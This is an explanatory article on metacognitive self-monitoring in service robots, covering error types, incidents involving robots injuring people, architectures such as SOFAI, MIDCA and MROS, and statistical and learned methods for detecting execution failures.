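# Metacognitive Self-Monitoring in Service Robots: Detecting Risks and Errors Around People

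## Service robots, the errors they make and what self-monitoring means

A service robot does useful tasks for people outside industrial production, for example in homes, shops, hotels or care homes. It works among people who have not been trained to use it, in rooms that change from hour to hour, and its errors can hurt someone. In metacognitive self-monitoring, one approach to this problem, part of the robot's software checks whether its perception, plan or movements are going wrong while it works, and changes what the robot does before anyone is hurt. The word metacognition comes from psychology, where it means monitoring one's own thinking and using the results to control it.

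A household robot might carry a bowl of hot soup from the stove to the table, past a child playing on the floor. Few robots at the end of 2026 do anything so delicate. The International Federation of Robotics surveyed 238 suppliers and counted almost 250,000 professional service robots sold in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics. It also counted about 34.2 million consumer robots, mostly mass-market household machines. These figures describe the sample and not the whole industry, according to the federation's release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape, are a small and fast-growing addition. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) put shipments in the first half of the year at more than 22,000. Counterpoint later counted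 over 16,000 more in the third quarter, which took the year's total past 38,000, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth. Other counts for the first half differ from Counterpoint's. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites 19,100 from the firm Smart Analytics Global, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. By Counterpoint's breakdown, more than 60% of the humanoids went into entertainment, performance, data collection and research, and about 19% into service and guidance. The federation adds that most humanoid applications are still specialised and often need a remote human operator.

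### How a current robot works

The soup robot's cameras supply images, encoders in its joints measure the position of the arm, and a force sensor at the wrist may measure the weight of the bowl. A planner, now often a language model, breaks the instruction "bring the soup to the table" into steps: find the bowl, grasp it, lift it, carry it, set it down. For each step, a policy, usually a trained neural network, turns the sensor readings into movements.

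Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. According to the survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), engineers build them by taking a model pretrained on images and text, which already has broad knowledge of objects and instructions, and training it further on recorded robot movements. Some VLAs output a movement as a string of discrete tokens, as a language model outputs words, while others generate continuous values. Many output a chunk, which is several future actions from a single pass through the network. Low-level motor controllers then drive each joint towards those targets many times a second.

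Chunks save computation but add risk around people. If the robot plays a one-second chunk to the end before it processes a new image, a running child can cover two metres in the meantime. A policy that uses only the current image has another weakness, because one image may not show what the robot has already done or how far the task has got. Engineers have responded by adding memory. Some have also added world models, networks that predict how the robot's actions will change a scene, so that the robot can compare candidate movements before making one.

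Even so, Qin and colleagues argue that better action prediction alone cannot guarantee that a robot will carry out long tasks reliably. Such tasks require the robot to track its progress, adjust the plan when the surroundings change and recover from failures, and VLA policies alone do not do this consistently. In their example, a robot that has pulled on a drawer must look again to see whether it opened before reaching inside or pulling again.

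The cited success rates are low. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks, the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.48% of attempts on average, without task-specific training. The best purpose-trained robot policy in the comparison, DM0.5, reached 19.34%, and the widely used π0.5 reached 6.91%. These results suggest that designers of general-purpose robots should treat failure as routine, although a hard simulated benchmark does not predict how often a robot with months of practice in one kitchen would drop a bowl.

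### Failure, hazard and harm

Everyday speech runs several words together here that engineers keep apart.

| Term | Meaning | In the soup example |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A defect in the hardware, the software or the training | A film of grease on the camera lens |
| Error | A wrong state inside the robot: a false estimate, a bad plan, an unsuitable command | The robot's map places the child half a metre from the true position |
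| Failure | The robot does not do what its task requires, whether or not anyone gets hurt | The arm bumps the child and the bowl falls |
| Hazard | A possible source of harm | Hot liquid near a child |
| Harm | The injury or damage itself | A burn |
| Risk | The probability of a harm combined with its severity | How likely a burn is on this trip, and how bad it would be |

A fault can cause an error, and an error can cause a failure, but neither step is inevitable. Grease on the lens has no effect if the child is out of the room, and nor does a wrong map if the robot's route keeps a wide margin. A hazard can exist without any fault, since hot soup near a child is dangerous even when every part of the robot works. Letting the soup cool for ten minutes lowers the risk by making a spill less severe, though no less likely.

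Small probabilities matter when many robots are in use. Suppose a robot spills soup on one trip in 1,000, and a child is within reach on one trip in ten. If the two are independent, the robot spills soup near a child once in 10,000 trips. At two trips a day, that is once in almost fourteen years for one household, but twice a day across 10,000 households. Assuming independence underestimates the risk, because a child close to the robot makes a spill more likely.

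A service robot can fail at a task without harming anyone, or harm someone while completing it. A robot that leaves a bowl of soup on the counter and arrives at the table without it has failed, but the only consequence is that someone stays hungry. A robot that delivers the soup on time but brushes a child's arm with the scalding bowl on the way has completed its task and hurt someone. *Expect the Unexpected* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2021), a paper on how people and organisations can help robots cope with failures, adopts a definition of failure as a degraded state of ability that makes behaviour deviate from "ideal, normal, or correct functionality". Under this definition, whether the child's injury counts as a failure depends on what the designer specified as "correct". If the specification covers only the arrival of the bowl, the trip was a success, and a monitor that predicts success will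 not raise an alarm.

### Where errors arise

Hardware errors are the most familiar kind. A worn gripper pad lets the bowl slip, or a loose joint adds a wobble. But they can be hard to trace. Honig and Oron-Gilad imagine a robot assistant in a shopping mall whose sensor malfunctions, so that it no longer recognises obstacles or people. Its diagnostic program finds no anomaly. The user sees a robot that behaves as if the mall were empty, even though the fault is in the hardware.

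A perception error occurs when a robot misreads the scene, even though its sensors may be working properly. For example, the robot's software may label the shoulder of a child crouching behind a chair as a cushion, or steam from a bowl may blur the camera image.

In a planning error, the robot may carry out each step perfectly, but the sequence is wrong. For example, the planner sends the robot through the play corner because that route is shortest, or has it hand the hot bowl to a four-year-old because the instruction was to give Anna her soup. *Metacognitive AI* (Wei, Shakarian and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that calls for AI systems to reason about their own processes, sorts AI failures in a similar way. It classifies a 2023 case, in which a San Francisco robotaxi dragged a woman for 20 feet, as a reasoning failure.

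Learned control adds errors that older robots did not have. Even when the image is clear and the planned step is right, the network can output a movement that tilts the bowl, perhaps because its training data included no bowl that full. No line of code contains the mistake. A VLA also makes errors harder to classify, because a single network handles both perception and movement. When it steers the arm towards the child, an engineer may not be able to tell whether the network failed to detect the child or detected the child and output a bad movement. The classes still help a designer, because checks on the camera, the plan and the movements catch different errors, but an actual accident will not always fit into one class.

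People are the remaining source of failures. A child may grab the robot's arm, a parent may give an ambiguous instruction, or a visitor may leave a bag in the doorway. Honig and Oron-Gilad point out that bystanders can cause a robot to freeze but can also help it recover. The real cases they describe include a security robot that ran over a child in a shopping mall in 2016 and kept going.

Nobody has a good count of how often each class occurs. Honig and Oron-Gilad complained in 2021 that information about robot failures was difficult to obtain, because companies would rather appear perfect than share their problems. Published research can't replace such a count, but it does show which problems engineers have studied. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety from 2021 to 2025 and found that most concentrate on physical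 safety, including collision avoidance, hardware failures and falls. Fewer deal with cybersecurity, standards or social issues.

### Two incidents

In early June 2026, a video of a humanoid robot kicking a small child in China went viral (Zwiezen, 2026, *Robot Kicks Small Child In Stomach During Event*). *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) gives the fullest account, drawing on the Yonhap news agency. The robot was performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang, in the north-west. A boy of kindergarten age leaned in close during a spinning kick, and the robot's foot hit him in the abdomen. He doubled up in pain but reportedly escaped serious injury. Local media identified the robot as a G1 from the Chinese company Unitree.

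The cause is in dispute. Lim describes shows of this type as displays of pre-programmed moves, and adds that robots like the G1 are still weak at recognising and avoiding sudden changes around them. But the boy's parents said that staff were operating the robot and that it was not autonomous, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) by RT en Español, a Russian state outlet. That claim rests on the parents' word. It is also unclear whether the robot was running any software that could detect a person.

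On either account, the robot may well have carried out its command correctly. If so, the kick caused harm without a failure of the task, like the soup that arrives and scalds. Software that compared the leg's actual path with its commanded path would have found no error until the foot hit the boy. Preventing the injury would have required checking that the space around the robot was clear, a barrier, or an attentive operator. Lim also mentions an earlier case in March, when a G1 swung its arm during a dance routine at a festival in Shanxi Province and injured a child.

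In the other incident, an industrial robot in South Korea reportedly mistook a man for a box and crushed him to death. Wei and colleagues cite a BBC report of November 2023 and class the death as a failure of perception. The machine was not a service robot, but a household robot could make the same error.

That classification goes further than the evidence they give. They cite no investigation, and "mistook a man for a box" could describe several different events. The robot's vision software might have labelled an image of a man as a box. A sensor might have been faulty. Or the robot might have had no means of telling people from boxes and gripped whatever stood in the pick-up position, in which case it made no relevant judgement to monitor. Only the first case is a recognition error, and only there might a measure of the software's confidence in its label have helped.

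### Monitoring one's own thinking

Wei and colleagues trace metacognition to the developmental psychologist John Flavell, who described it in 1979 as cognition about cognition. In 1990 the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens, who studied human memory, split thinking into two levels, a structure that engineers can use. At the object level, a student reads a page and tries to memorise it, and at the meta level the student judges how well they have learned it. Monitoring is the flow of information up from the object level to the meta level, and control is the flow of instructions back down, such as to read the page again, move on or stop. The meta level works from a model of the object level, and that model can be wrong, as when a student feels sure of a page and then fails the test on it.

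A robot's object level consists of the processes that perceive, plan and act. Its meta level monitors and adjusts those processes. The self-monitor is the part that checks, during operation, whether the robot's perception, plan or action is going wrong. In the soup robot, it might receive the person detector's confidence, the difference between the bowl's expected and measured weight, and the time since the last visible progress. It might then command the robot to slow down, look again, set the bowl down or call an adult. The roboticist Sven Behnke is among those who have proposed such self-monitoring for service robots.

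A camera system that detects a child and steers the robot around her is doing object-level work, however well it does it. Metacognition is assessing whether the camera system's output can be trusted at that moment, such as when the lens is steamed up and the lights are off. A robot with excellent obstacle avoidance but no self-monitor will drive into whatever its obstacle avoidance misses, because nothing checks whether that output is reliable.

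Wei and colleagues put the difference in symbols. An ordinary AI system computes y = f(x), where x is the input, such as a camera image, and y the output, such as a movement. Metacognition adds a second function, g, and the designer can connect it in several ways. One of their arrangements is a switch:

output = f(x) if g(x) accepts the input, and h(x) otherwise

Here f would be the robot's normal policy, g the self-monitor and h a simpler, safer fallback that the robot switches to after an alarm. In this version g receives only the input, so it can reject an image from a dark kitchen but not a jerky movement that f is about to produce. In another arrangement g also receives f's output and internal parameters, and g's result goes into an adapted version of f. The errors a monitor can catch depend on what its designer lets it measure. Wei and colleagues ask only that a metacognitive system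 adapt to a changing environment "or at least know when it is incapable".

### False alarms and missed failures

Self-monitoring software can be wrong in two ways. It can raise a false alarm, which is a warning when nothing is wrong, or it can let through a missed failure, giving no warning when something is. Most monitors compute a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Reducing both requires a score that separates good trips from bad ones more cleanly.

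Because most trips go well, false alarms can outnumber true ones even with a fairly accurate monitor. Suppose ten trips in 1,000 go wrong, and the monitor catches nine of them but also raises an alarm on 5% of the good trips. The family gets nine true alarms and about fifty false ones, so roughly one alarm in seven is real. After a few weeks of meals delayed by false alarms, someone will want to turn the monitor off.

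Like a missed failure, a false alarm can be dangerous when a robot is carrying hot soup, because braking hard for no reason can spill the soup onto a child beside it. How much harm a false alarm does depends on how the robot responds, and a gradual stop does less harm than an abrupt one.

Both terms also depend on what counts as "wrong". Engineers commonly train and test monitors on rollouts, which are complete runs of a policy on a task, each labeled a success or a failure. If the label records only whether the bowl reached the table, the trip that scalded the child is labeled a success. Testers would then score a monitor as correct if it gave no warning on that trip, and would count a warning as a false alarm.

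## Architectures that let a robot watch and adjust its own reasoning

A self-monitor's warning protects people only if another part of the robot acts on it. The robot's architecture, the way its software components connect, determines which data the self-monitor receives and what it can change. Researchers have proposed dozens of architectures with a meta level, a layer that monitors and adjusts the robot's reasoning. Some have the robot reason longer about an uncertain step, while others have it correct its own knowledge or switch to different software.

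### Behnke's conscious service robots

Behnke (2025) notes in *Towards Conscious Service Robots* that learned models work well on data like those they were trained on, but less well on unfamiliar data, which is a problem because homes keep changing and robots wear out. People adapt to such changes quickly. Behnke suspects this is because of how the human mind is organised, and wants robots to copy its key elements.

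The scheme comes from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues. C0 is unconscious processing, which handles fast, routine work such as recognising a bowl or keeping one's balance. C1 is global availability, in which the brain selects a little information and shares it with all its specialised parts so that they can settle on one course of action. C2 is self-monitoring, which lets people judge their confidence, notice their own errors and know what they don't know. C1 and C2 are largely independent, but Behnke expects a robot to gain most from having both. Suppose steam lowers the confidence of the soup robot's person detector. Sharing that low confidence across the system lets the planner change the route and the arm slow down, whereas the arm would carry on at full speed if the information stayed inside the vision software.

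Self-monitoring in this plan begins with a learned world model. Several futures are usually plausible, so the model includes hidden variables for what the robot cannot know, such as whether the child is about to stand up. The robot samples values for these variables and plays each case forward. Every sampled future gets a return, a number that scores how well it goes. For a plan *a* and sampled futures z₁ to zₙ, the robot can estimate three quantities:

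- average = (1/n) × Σ R(a, zᵢ)
- variance = (1/n) × Σ (R(a, zᵢ) − average)²
- worst case = the smallest R(a, zᵢ)

Suppose the short route past the child scores 10 in 99 out of 100 futures, and −200 in the one where the child jumps up and the soup scalds her. The average is 7.9 and the variance about 437. A detour through the hall always scores 7. A robot that goes by the average takes the short route, but it would take the detour if it gave enough weight to the worst case. High variance can also be a reason to gather information first, for instance by turning the camera towards the child. Behnke wants policies that gather information when necessary and avoid danger. While the robot carries out a skill, its software would also compare sensor readings with the expected outcome to catch errors.

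The worst case here is only the worst future the robot happened to sample. With 20 samples, the robot misses a one-in-100 future about four times out of five. If the training data contained no examples of a child jumping up, the model may never generate that future, however many samples the robot draws.

Behnke's paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiment on self-monitoring. The programme's methods "shall be developed" first in simulation and later on real robots.

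### Fast and slow solvers

Behnke also draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. The SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI) architecture implements this distinction in software. Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2022) tested it on simulated navigation in *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*. A fast solver first answers every problem using past experience and attaches a confidence level to its answer. A metacognitive module then decides in two stages whether to accept it.

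The first stage takes little computation. In the test, the module accepted the fast solver's move at once if the system had already moved from that square more than 200 times, if the current trip was earning more than 80% of the usual reward, and if confidence exceeded 0.4. The confidence threshold sets how much risk the system takes, so a cautious designer would raise it.

If any condition fails, the second stage works out whether slow reasoning is worth its cost. The cost is the time the slow solver usually needs, divided by the time left for the trip. Once the slow solver has some experience, the module calls on it only if

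cost ≤ 1 and (expected reward of slow solver − expected reward of fast solver) / cost > threshold

Otherwise it accepts the fast answer. The threshold was zero in the test, so any expected improvement justified slow reasoning if there was time.

Ganapini and colleagues ran the system on ten random nine-by-nine grids, with 1,000 trips on each. Certain squares and moves carried penalties, and one move in ten did not go as intended. The combined system earned more reward in less time than either solver alone. At first it relied mostly on the slow solver, but after about 450 trips it used the fast one more often.

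Neither stage has an option to do nothing. When time is short, the module accepts the fast answer even if confidence is low. That is reasonable on a grid, but a robot beside a child should stop if its confidence is low and time is short.

Yan, Fabiano and Abate (2026), in *Dual Process Motion Planning*, brought the design closer to robotics. A neural network proposes a path, and the metacognitive module accepts it only if a check shows that it reaches the goal without a collision. Otherwise the module calls a slower planner. The table gives averages over six kinds of simulated obstacle course, with 500 problems of each kind. The slow planner in these tests is model predictive control, which repeatedly computes the best movements for a short period ahead.

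| Planner | Success | Mean time | 90th percentile of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 36.4% | 0.23 s | 0.31 s |
| Slow planner alone | 84.8% | 5.71 s | 7.09 s |
| Both, with the check | 85.1% | 4.98 s | 8.09 s |

The combination saved time on average but made the slowest cases slower, because the robot runs both planners on hard problems. With a different slow planner that already took only 0.66 seconds, adding the network raised success from 82.0% to 84.1% but increased the mean time to 0.98 seconds. The accepted fast paths also tended to be longer, or to pass closer to obstacles, than those from model predictive control. For a robot carrying hot soup, the reduced clearance could matter more than the time saved.

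The system also computes a confidence score for the network's proposals. Yan and colleagues considered using it to choose which rejected paths the slow planner could start from, but the score did not predict feasibility reliably enough. Their result favours an explicit check over a solver's own confidence, wherever a check is possible. The check depends on an accurate map, though, and in these two-dimensional simulations the program had the position of every obstacle. If a kitchen robot's map puts a child in the wrong place, a path that hits her can pass the check. When the slow planner finds nothing in time, the system falls back on the network's best proposal, even though that path has already failed the check. A robot in a home would have to stand still instead.

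The same scheme can work for robots that plan with a language model. *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a version of SOFAI that uses a language model as the fast solver and a reasoning model as the slower one.

### MIDCA: repairing faulty reasoning

The metacognitive integrated dual-cycle architecture (MIDCA) tries to diagnose why its reasoning went wrong, whereas SOFAI chooses between solvers without diagnosing their errors. *Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) describes the first complete implementation of MIDCA's metacognitive cycle.

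MIDCA has two loops with matching phases: perceive or monitor, interpret, evaluate, choose a goal, plan and act. The lower loop deals with the world, while the upper loop deals with a trace of the lower one, a record in which mental states alternate with the processes that changed them. Each recorded state holds seven items, including the current goal, the current plan and any discrepancy between what the agent expected and what it observed. After every phase of the lower loop, the upper loop runs once and compares the trace with its own expectations. For example, if planning begins with a goal, a plan should exist when planning ends, and a missing plan means the reasoning has failed.

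The test case is a simulated gardener that must kill invasive plants and preserve native ones. It does not know that herbicide also kills plants in neighbouring squares. The repair runs as follows:

1. The gardener sprays an invasive plant, and a native plant beside it dies. The lower loop registers the discrepancy but finds no explanation.
2. The upper loop finds that an explanation is missing from the trace. It retrieves a stored pattern that fits the case: the agent sprayed, nobody else was nearby, so its knowledge of spraying must be incomplete.
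3. The upper loop sets itself the goal of learning what spraying does, and runs a learning program on examples from failed plans.
4. The program infers that spraying also kills plants in an adjacent square. MIDCA adds this effect to its description of the action, and later plans take it into account.

A soup robot built this way might learn after a spill that a full bowl slops over when the robot turns quickly.

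Cox and colleagues ran two experiments of 2,000 random trials each on a ten-by-ten grid, with one to 20 goals per problem. The metacognitive agent achieved more of its goals than a standard planning agent in both experiments, though its advantage was smaller in the second, where native plants stood next to invasive ones less often. But the standard agent could not learn, so the experiments don't show how much of the advantage came from metacognition and how much from learning. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison with an ordinary learner is hard to design, because they regard deliberate, goal-driven learning as metacognitive in itself. They also warn that reasoning about reasoning can waste resources when time is short.

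For safety, the timing of the repair is a bigger limitation. Cox and colleagues distinguish explanatory metacognition after a failure from immediate metacognition during the task and anticipatory metacognition before it. Their experiments test only the first kind, and the agent learns only after a plant has died. A designer could let the soup robot make its mistakes in simulation or with cold water, but in front of a child the robot would need the other two kinds.

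### Metacontrol: switching to another configuration

Metacontrol has the more modest aim of reconfiguring a robot's software when something goes wrong. Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), open-source software in which small programs called nodes exchange messages. *MROS* (Bozhinoski, Garzon Oviedo and colleagues, 2020) adds a meta-controller that monitors and reconfigures these nodes.

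One set of monitors checks whether the right nodes are running with the right settings. Another estimates energy use and safety, defined as the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead divided by the robot's braking distance. When a node fails or an estimate crosses its limit, the meta-controller picks the best alternative configuration that meets the requirements from a list engineers have prepared. It then stops the nodes it no longer needs and starts new ones. For example, it can replace a failed laser scanner with a camera, or lower the robot's top speed and keep it further away from obstacles.

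The team compared robots with and without the meta-controller in 6,727 runs of a simulated factory. They introduced unexpected obstacles, higher power consumption and sensor failures. A run succeeded only if the robot reached its goal and stayed within its safety and energy limits for most of the trip.

| Measure | Without meta-controller | With meta-controller |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time beyond the safety limit | 2.5% | 0.96% |
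| Share of time beyond the energy limit | 2.98% | 1.86% |
| Successful runs, excluding laser failures | 65.2% | 78.5% |
| Successful runs after laser failure | 0% | 73% |

Part of this gain comes from having a spare sensor. The robots without a meta-controller could not switch to the camera, so a laser failure always ended their run. Bozhinoski and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that their software can exploit such redundancy. The safety figure measures closeness to obstacles of any kind, not injuries.

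Each reconfiguration took about 4.3 seconds, long enough for a running child to cover more than eight metres. Metacontrol could help the soup robot cope with a failed sensor, but a separate, much faster mechanism would have to stop the arm.

### What the architectures record, and how well they work

*How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, by Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025), is the most complete inventory of metacognitive architectures. They searched 16 databases and found 101 relevant reports. The review lists the number of architectures as 36 in the abstract, 37 in the results and 35 in the discussion. It covers only systems that keep a record of their own reasoning over time, so MROS, whose model describes only the robot's present state, falls outside its scope.

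Most of the architectures record events such as inferences, memory retrievals and decisions, usually with their inputs and outputs. Some also record the current goal, the reasons for a choice or a level of confidence. More than half store this information purely as symbols, and only one stores it purely as numerical data like that used by neural networks. This approach suits VLAs poorly because they may have no separate step that software could log as a decision.

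About half of the architectures have one object level and one meta level, which leaves open what checks the meta level. One system has five layers, each monitoring the layer below. Another has two meta levels that monitor each other for abnormal behaviour. Both designs add software that can also fail.

The evidence that these designs work is limited. Nolte and colleagues found quantitative tests of the same agent with and without its record of its own reasoning for only six systems, about 17% of the architectures they reviewed. Five did better with the record, including MIDCA and a tutoring program that recommended valid resources 98% of the time instead of 71%. The sixth generally did worse with it, except on randomised or smaller versions of its task. No study compared one architecture with another. Almost all the tests used simple games, puzzles or simulations. They found only one real-world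 experiment, in which a robot played games about as hard as noughts and crosses.

More recent work has left much of this gap open. In *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, Shakarian (2026) finds that most new systems correct perception or the output of language models, and that very few control how much reasoning a task receives. Datasets and benchmarks are also lacking. Shakarian argues that researchers should judge an error signal by its effect on the whole system. In one system that turns mathematics problems into equations, fewer than half of the error signals were correct, yet the system solved 87.7% of the problems. A false alarm in that system triggers an extra call to a stronger language model, whereas one in a robot carrying soup may cause a sudden stop.

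### Does self-monitoring need consciousness?

Behnke uses the word "conscious" for a set of functions. Robots with C1 and C2 would "behave as if they were conscious" in that they would know that they are seeing something, express confidence in it and report it to others. Nolte and colleagues use their terms in a similar way, following a distinction by the philosopher Ned Block. They are concerned with the information "the food is spicy", which a planner can use when deciding to add yoghurt, and not with what it is like to taste something spicy. In *AI Awareness* (2025), Li, Shi and colleagues recommend that researchers study measurable awareness and set subjective experience aside until there is a convincing test for it.

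Critics can reply that ordinary monitoring software already performs these functions. MROS detects faults in its own components and responds to them, and its designers never mention consciousness. Nolte and colleagues compare metacognitive monitoring to the automatic analysis of software logs, and note that "self-healing" programs also repair themselves. Even global availability has a rough equivalent in ROS, where any node can subscribe to another's messages.

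Unlike a message system, C1 in Behnke's account also selects information, letting only a few items into working memory and committing to one interpretation of them. Behnke argues that this helps people handle new situations, because whatever they leave out can change without affecting what they know about the task. MROS can only switch between configurations that engineers foresaw. Behnke offers the analogy with people but does not test whether this selection bottleneck helps a robot cope with an unfamiliar kitchen. Researchers could find out by testing the same robot with and without the bottleneck.

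The child's safety depends on how often the self-monitor is wrong, how quickly it responds and whether its warnings reach the software that moves the arm. It does not depend on whether the robot has experiences. Two robots with the same sensors, software and stopping times would burn her equally often, even if only one of them felt anything. Calling the robot conscious could still do harm, because a parent who hears this may leave it alone with the child sooner than its test results justify. Li and colleagues list false anthropomorphism, the mistaken attribution of human qualities, among the ethical problems of more aware AI.

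## Comparing what happens with what the robot expected

A self-monitor can recognise an error only if it has a standard to compare events with. In execution monitoring, that standard comes from the robot's own plan. Each action has preconditions that must hold before it starts, an expected course, and effects that should hold when it ends. Before the soup robot sets off, the bowl should be in its gripper and the way to the table should be clear. On the way, the load on its wrist should stay constant while the distance to the table shrinks. At the end, the bowl should be on the table and the gripper should be empty. A mismatch at any of these points means that either the action or the expectation was wrong.

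Some checks need little more than a clock and a map. *Programming Robot Behaviors with Execution Management Functions* (2021) lists two: whether the robot has exceeded the maximum expected time, and whether it is moving away from its destination. Preconditions take more care because they can stop being true. The table may be clear when the robot plans its trip, but a minute later a child may put a toy where the bowl should go. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* (2013) therefore defines a monitoring interval, which runs from when a precondition becomes true to when the action depends on it. Checking outside this interval is pointless, and even checks within it have drawbacks, such as turning the camera away from the child to look at the table.

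Engineers can write such expectations as rules. *Bilişsel Robotlarda Eylem Gözetimi* ("Action Monitoring in Cognitive Robots"), a 2014 paper by Kapotoglu, Koc and colleagues, describes a wheeled robot with timed logical rules for going to an object, grasping it and releasing it. One rule required the robot to keep moving until it was near the object. Another was broken if there was a sudden loud noise while the robot was near the object. The team caused four errors by hand, and the robot detected all of them. When someone knocked over a skittle, the microphone picked up the fall before the robot had checked its gripper. This single demonstration gives no error rate, but it shows how a second type of sensor can produce an earlier warning.

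### Testing the weight of the bowl

A rule about a measured quantity needs a tolerance, because sensor readings vary even when nothing is wrong. Engineers call the difference between the measured and the predicted value a residual. A common test squares it and divides by the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

d = (measured value − predicted value)² / variance

If the errors of a healthy robot follow a normal distribution, d follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The designer chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms and looks up the matching threshold, which is 6.63 for a rate of 1%, according to the University of Arizona's *χ2 distribution critical values*.

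Suppose the soup robot expects a load of 6.0 N, with a standard deviation of 0.4 N, and measures 4.6 N:

d = (4.6 − 6.0)² / 0.4² = 1.96 / 0.16 = 12.25

This is well above the threshold of 6.63, so the monitor raises an alarm. A healthy robot would produce a reading this far off less than once in 2,000 tests. The threshold corresponds to a difference of about 1.03 N, or roughly 100 ml of soup, so a single reading will usually not reveal a smaller spill. The test also does not identify the cause. Soup may have spilled, a child may be pushing the bowl up from below, or the arm may have dipped quickly.

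The result depends heavily on the variance. If the true standard deviation were 0.8 N, d would be only 3.06 and the same reading would be unremarkable. In *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, Cline, Macaranas and Farzan (2026) apply the test to a robot's task progress, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. They tune their filter until d averages about one on healthy runs, as it would if the variance were correct.

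Real errors may not follow a normal distribution either. *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference* (2021) avoids that assumption by using Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its mean, whatever its distribution. This makes fault detection less sensitive. For a single measurement, the 1% threshold is ten standard deviations, so the bowl would have to lose 4 N, two thirds of its weight, before the robot reacted.

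### Ten tests a second

A false-alarm rate of 1% per test can still produce frequent false alarms if the robot tests often. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) gives the average number of tests between false alarms as one divided by the rate, which is 100 here. At ten independent tests a second, the soup robot would have a false alarm about every ten seconds. A 30-second trip would have three on average, and only about one trip in twenty would have none.

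One way to reduce false alarms is to require several high readings in a row. Cline and colleagues point out that requiring K of them cuts the false-alarm rate from p to roughly p^K but delays the alarm by at least K − 1 readings. With K = 3, a rate of one in 100 falls to about one in a million.

This filter suits sudden, large losses better than small ones. Suppose about 40 ml of soup has run down the outside of the bowl and the load is 0.4 N too low. Each reading has only a 6% chance of crossing the threshold, so three in a row are rare. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects small losses better because it adds up weak evidence. In one version, the software measures each shortfall in standard deviations, subtracts 0.5 and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the total reaches 12. The table compares the rules for the soup robot, assuming independent,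 normally distributed errors.

| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a loss of 1.4 N | Average time to detect a loss of 0.4 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading above 6.63 | 10 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Three readings in a row above 6.63 | 28 hours | 0.5 seconds | 9 minutes |
| Running total of 12 | 29 hours | 0.5 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

In a real kitchen, false alarms would be more frequent than this, because sloshing soup can disturb the load for a second or more, so high readings tend to occur together. Designers can account for this by basing the threshold on whole runs instead of single readings. They record the highest score from each of many successful runs and choose a threshold that only 1% of those runs exceed. These scores already include the effects of sloshing. Most recent monitors for learned policies set their thresholds from successful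 runs, as Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan note in *FailBench* (2026).

A per-run threshold has to be higher, about 17.2 for a trip of 300 independent readings. The reading of 4.6 N, which scored 12.25, would then no longer trigger an alarm by itself. But if the soup really has gone, about one in four of the following readings will exceed the higher threshold, and the alarm will come after 0.4 seconds on average.

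A monitor needs a separate rule for missing data. Cline and colleagues built a detector that stops declaring new faults when it has gone too long without a measurement, and in their simulations, outages lasting tens of readings substantially delayed detection. Near a child, a monitor that loses its sensor and reports nothing is dangerous, because the rest of the robot may carry on as if nothing were wrong. Qin and colleagues describe a system that reports "unknown" when evidence is missing, which would let the robot slow down.

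### Learning what each step should look like

Measurements of weight and position can miss errors. If a robot picks up orange juice instead of apple juice, its gripper is closed and its force sensor registers a load, as expected. Sliwowski and Lee (2025) use this example in *ConditionNET* to argue for cameras. But an engineer cannot easily write down what a successful pour looks like in an image, so Sliwowski and Lee trained a network to learn it.

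Sliwowski and Lee's network takes a camera image and a description of the current action, and classifies the image as showing the action's precondition, its effect, or neither. The program that sequences the robot's steps supplies the expected answer, and eight mismatched images in a row count as an error. The system separated normal from faulty execution with 97% accuracy on a dataset of 544 remote-controlled demonstrations of tasks such as pouring and wiping, and with 89% accuracy on an older dataset from a different robot. Evaluating six actions took 21 milliseconds, compared with about 14 seconds for ChatGPT-4. However, Sliwowski and Lee trained the network on each dataset before testing, and they found that it generalised poorly to robots that were not in its training data.

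In one of Sliwowski and Lee's demonstrations, a person pulled the arm while it was pouring, and liquid spilled. The network's output changed to "neither" at that moment, but the system raised no alarm until the pouring phase had ended. The researchers had switched error detection off for that phase because images from the middle of an action are ambiguous. The same delay would matter for the soup robot, which passes the child in the middle of carrying the soup. Dividing the carry into shorter steps, each with an effect to check, would shorten the delay but not eliminate it.

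### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so an engineer can ask it whether a step succeeded. AHA, published in 2024, is one such model, trained on simulated robot failures. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a successor on more than 36,000 examples from simulation and real robots. They produced most of the failures artificially, for instance by pairing an unchanged recording with an altered instruction. Guardian compares images from before and after each step and can also check a plan before the robot starts.

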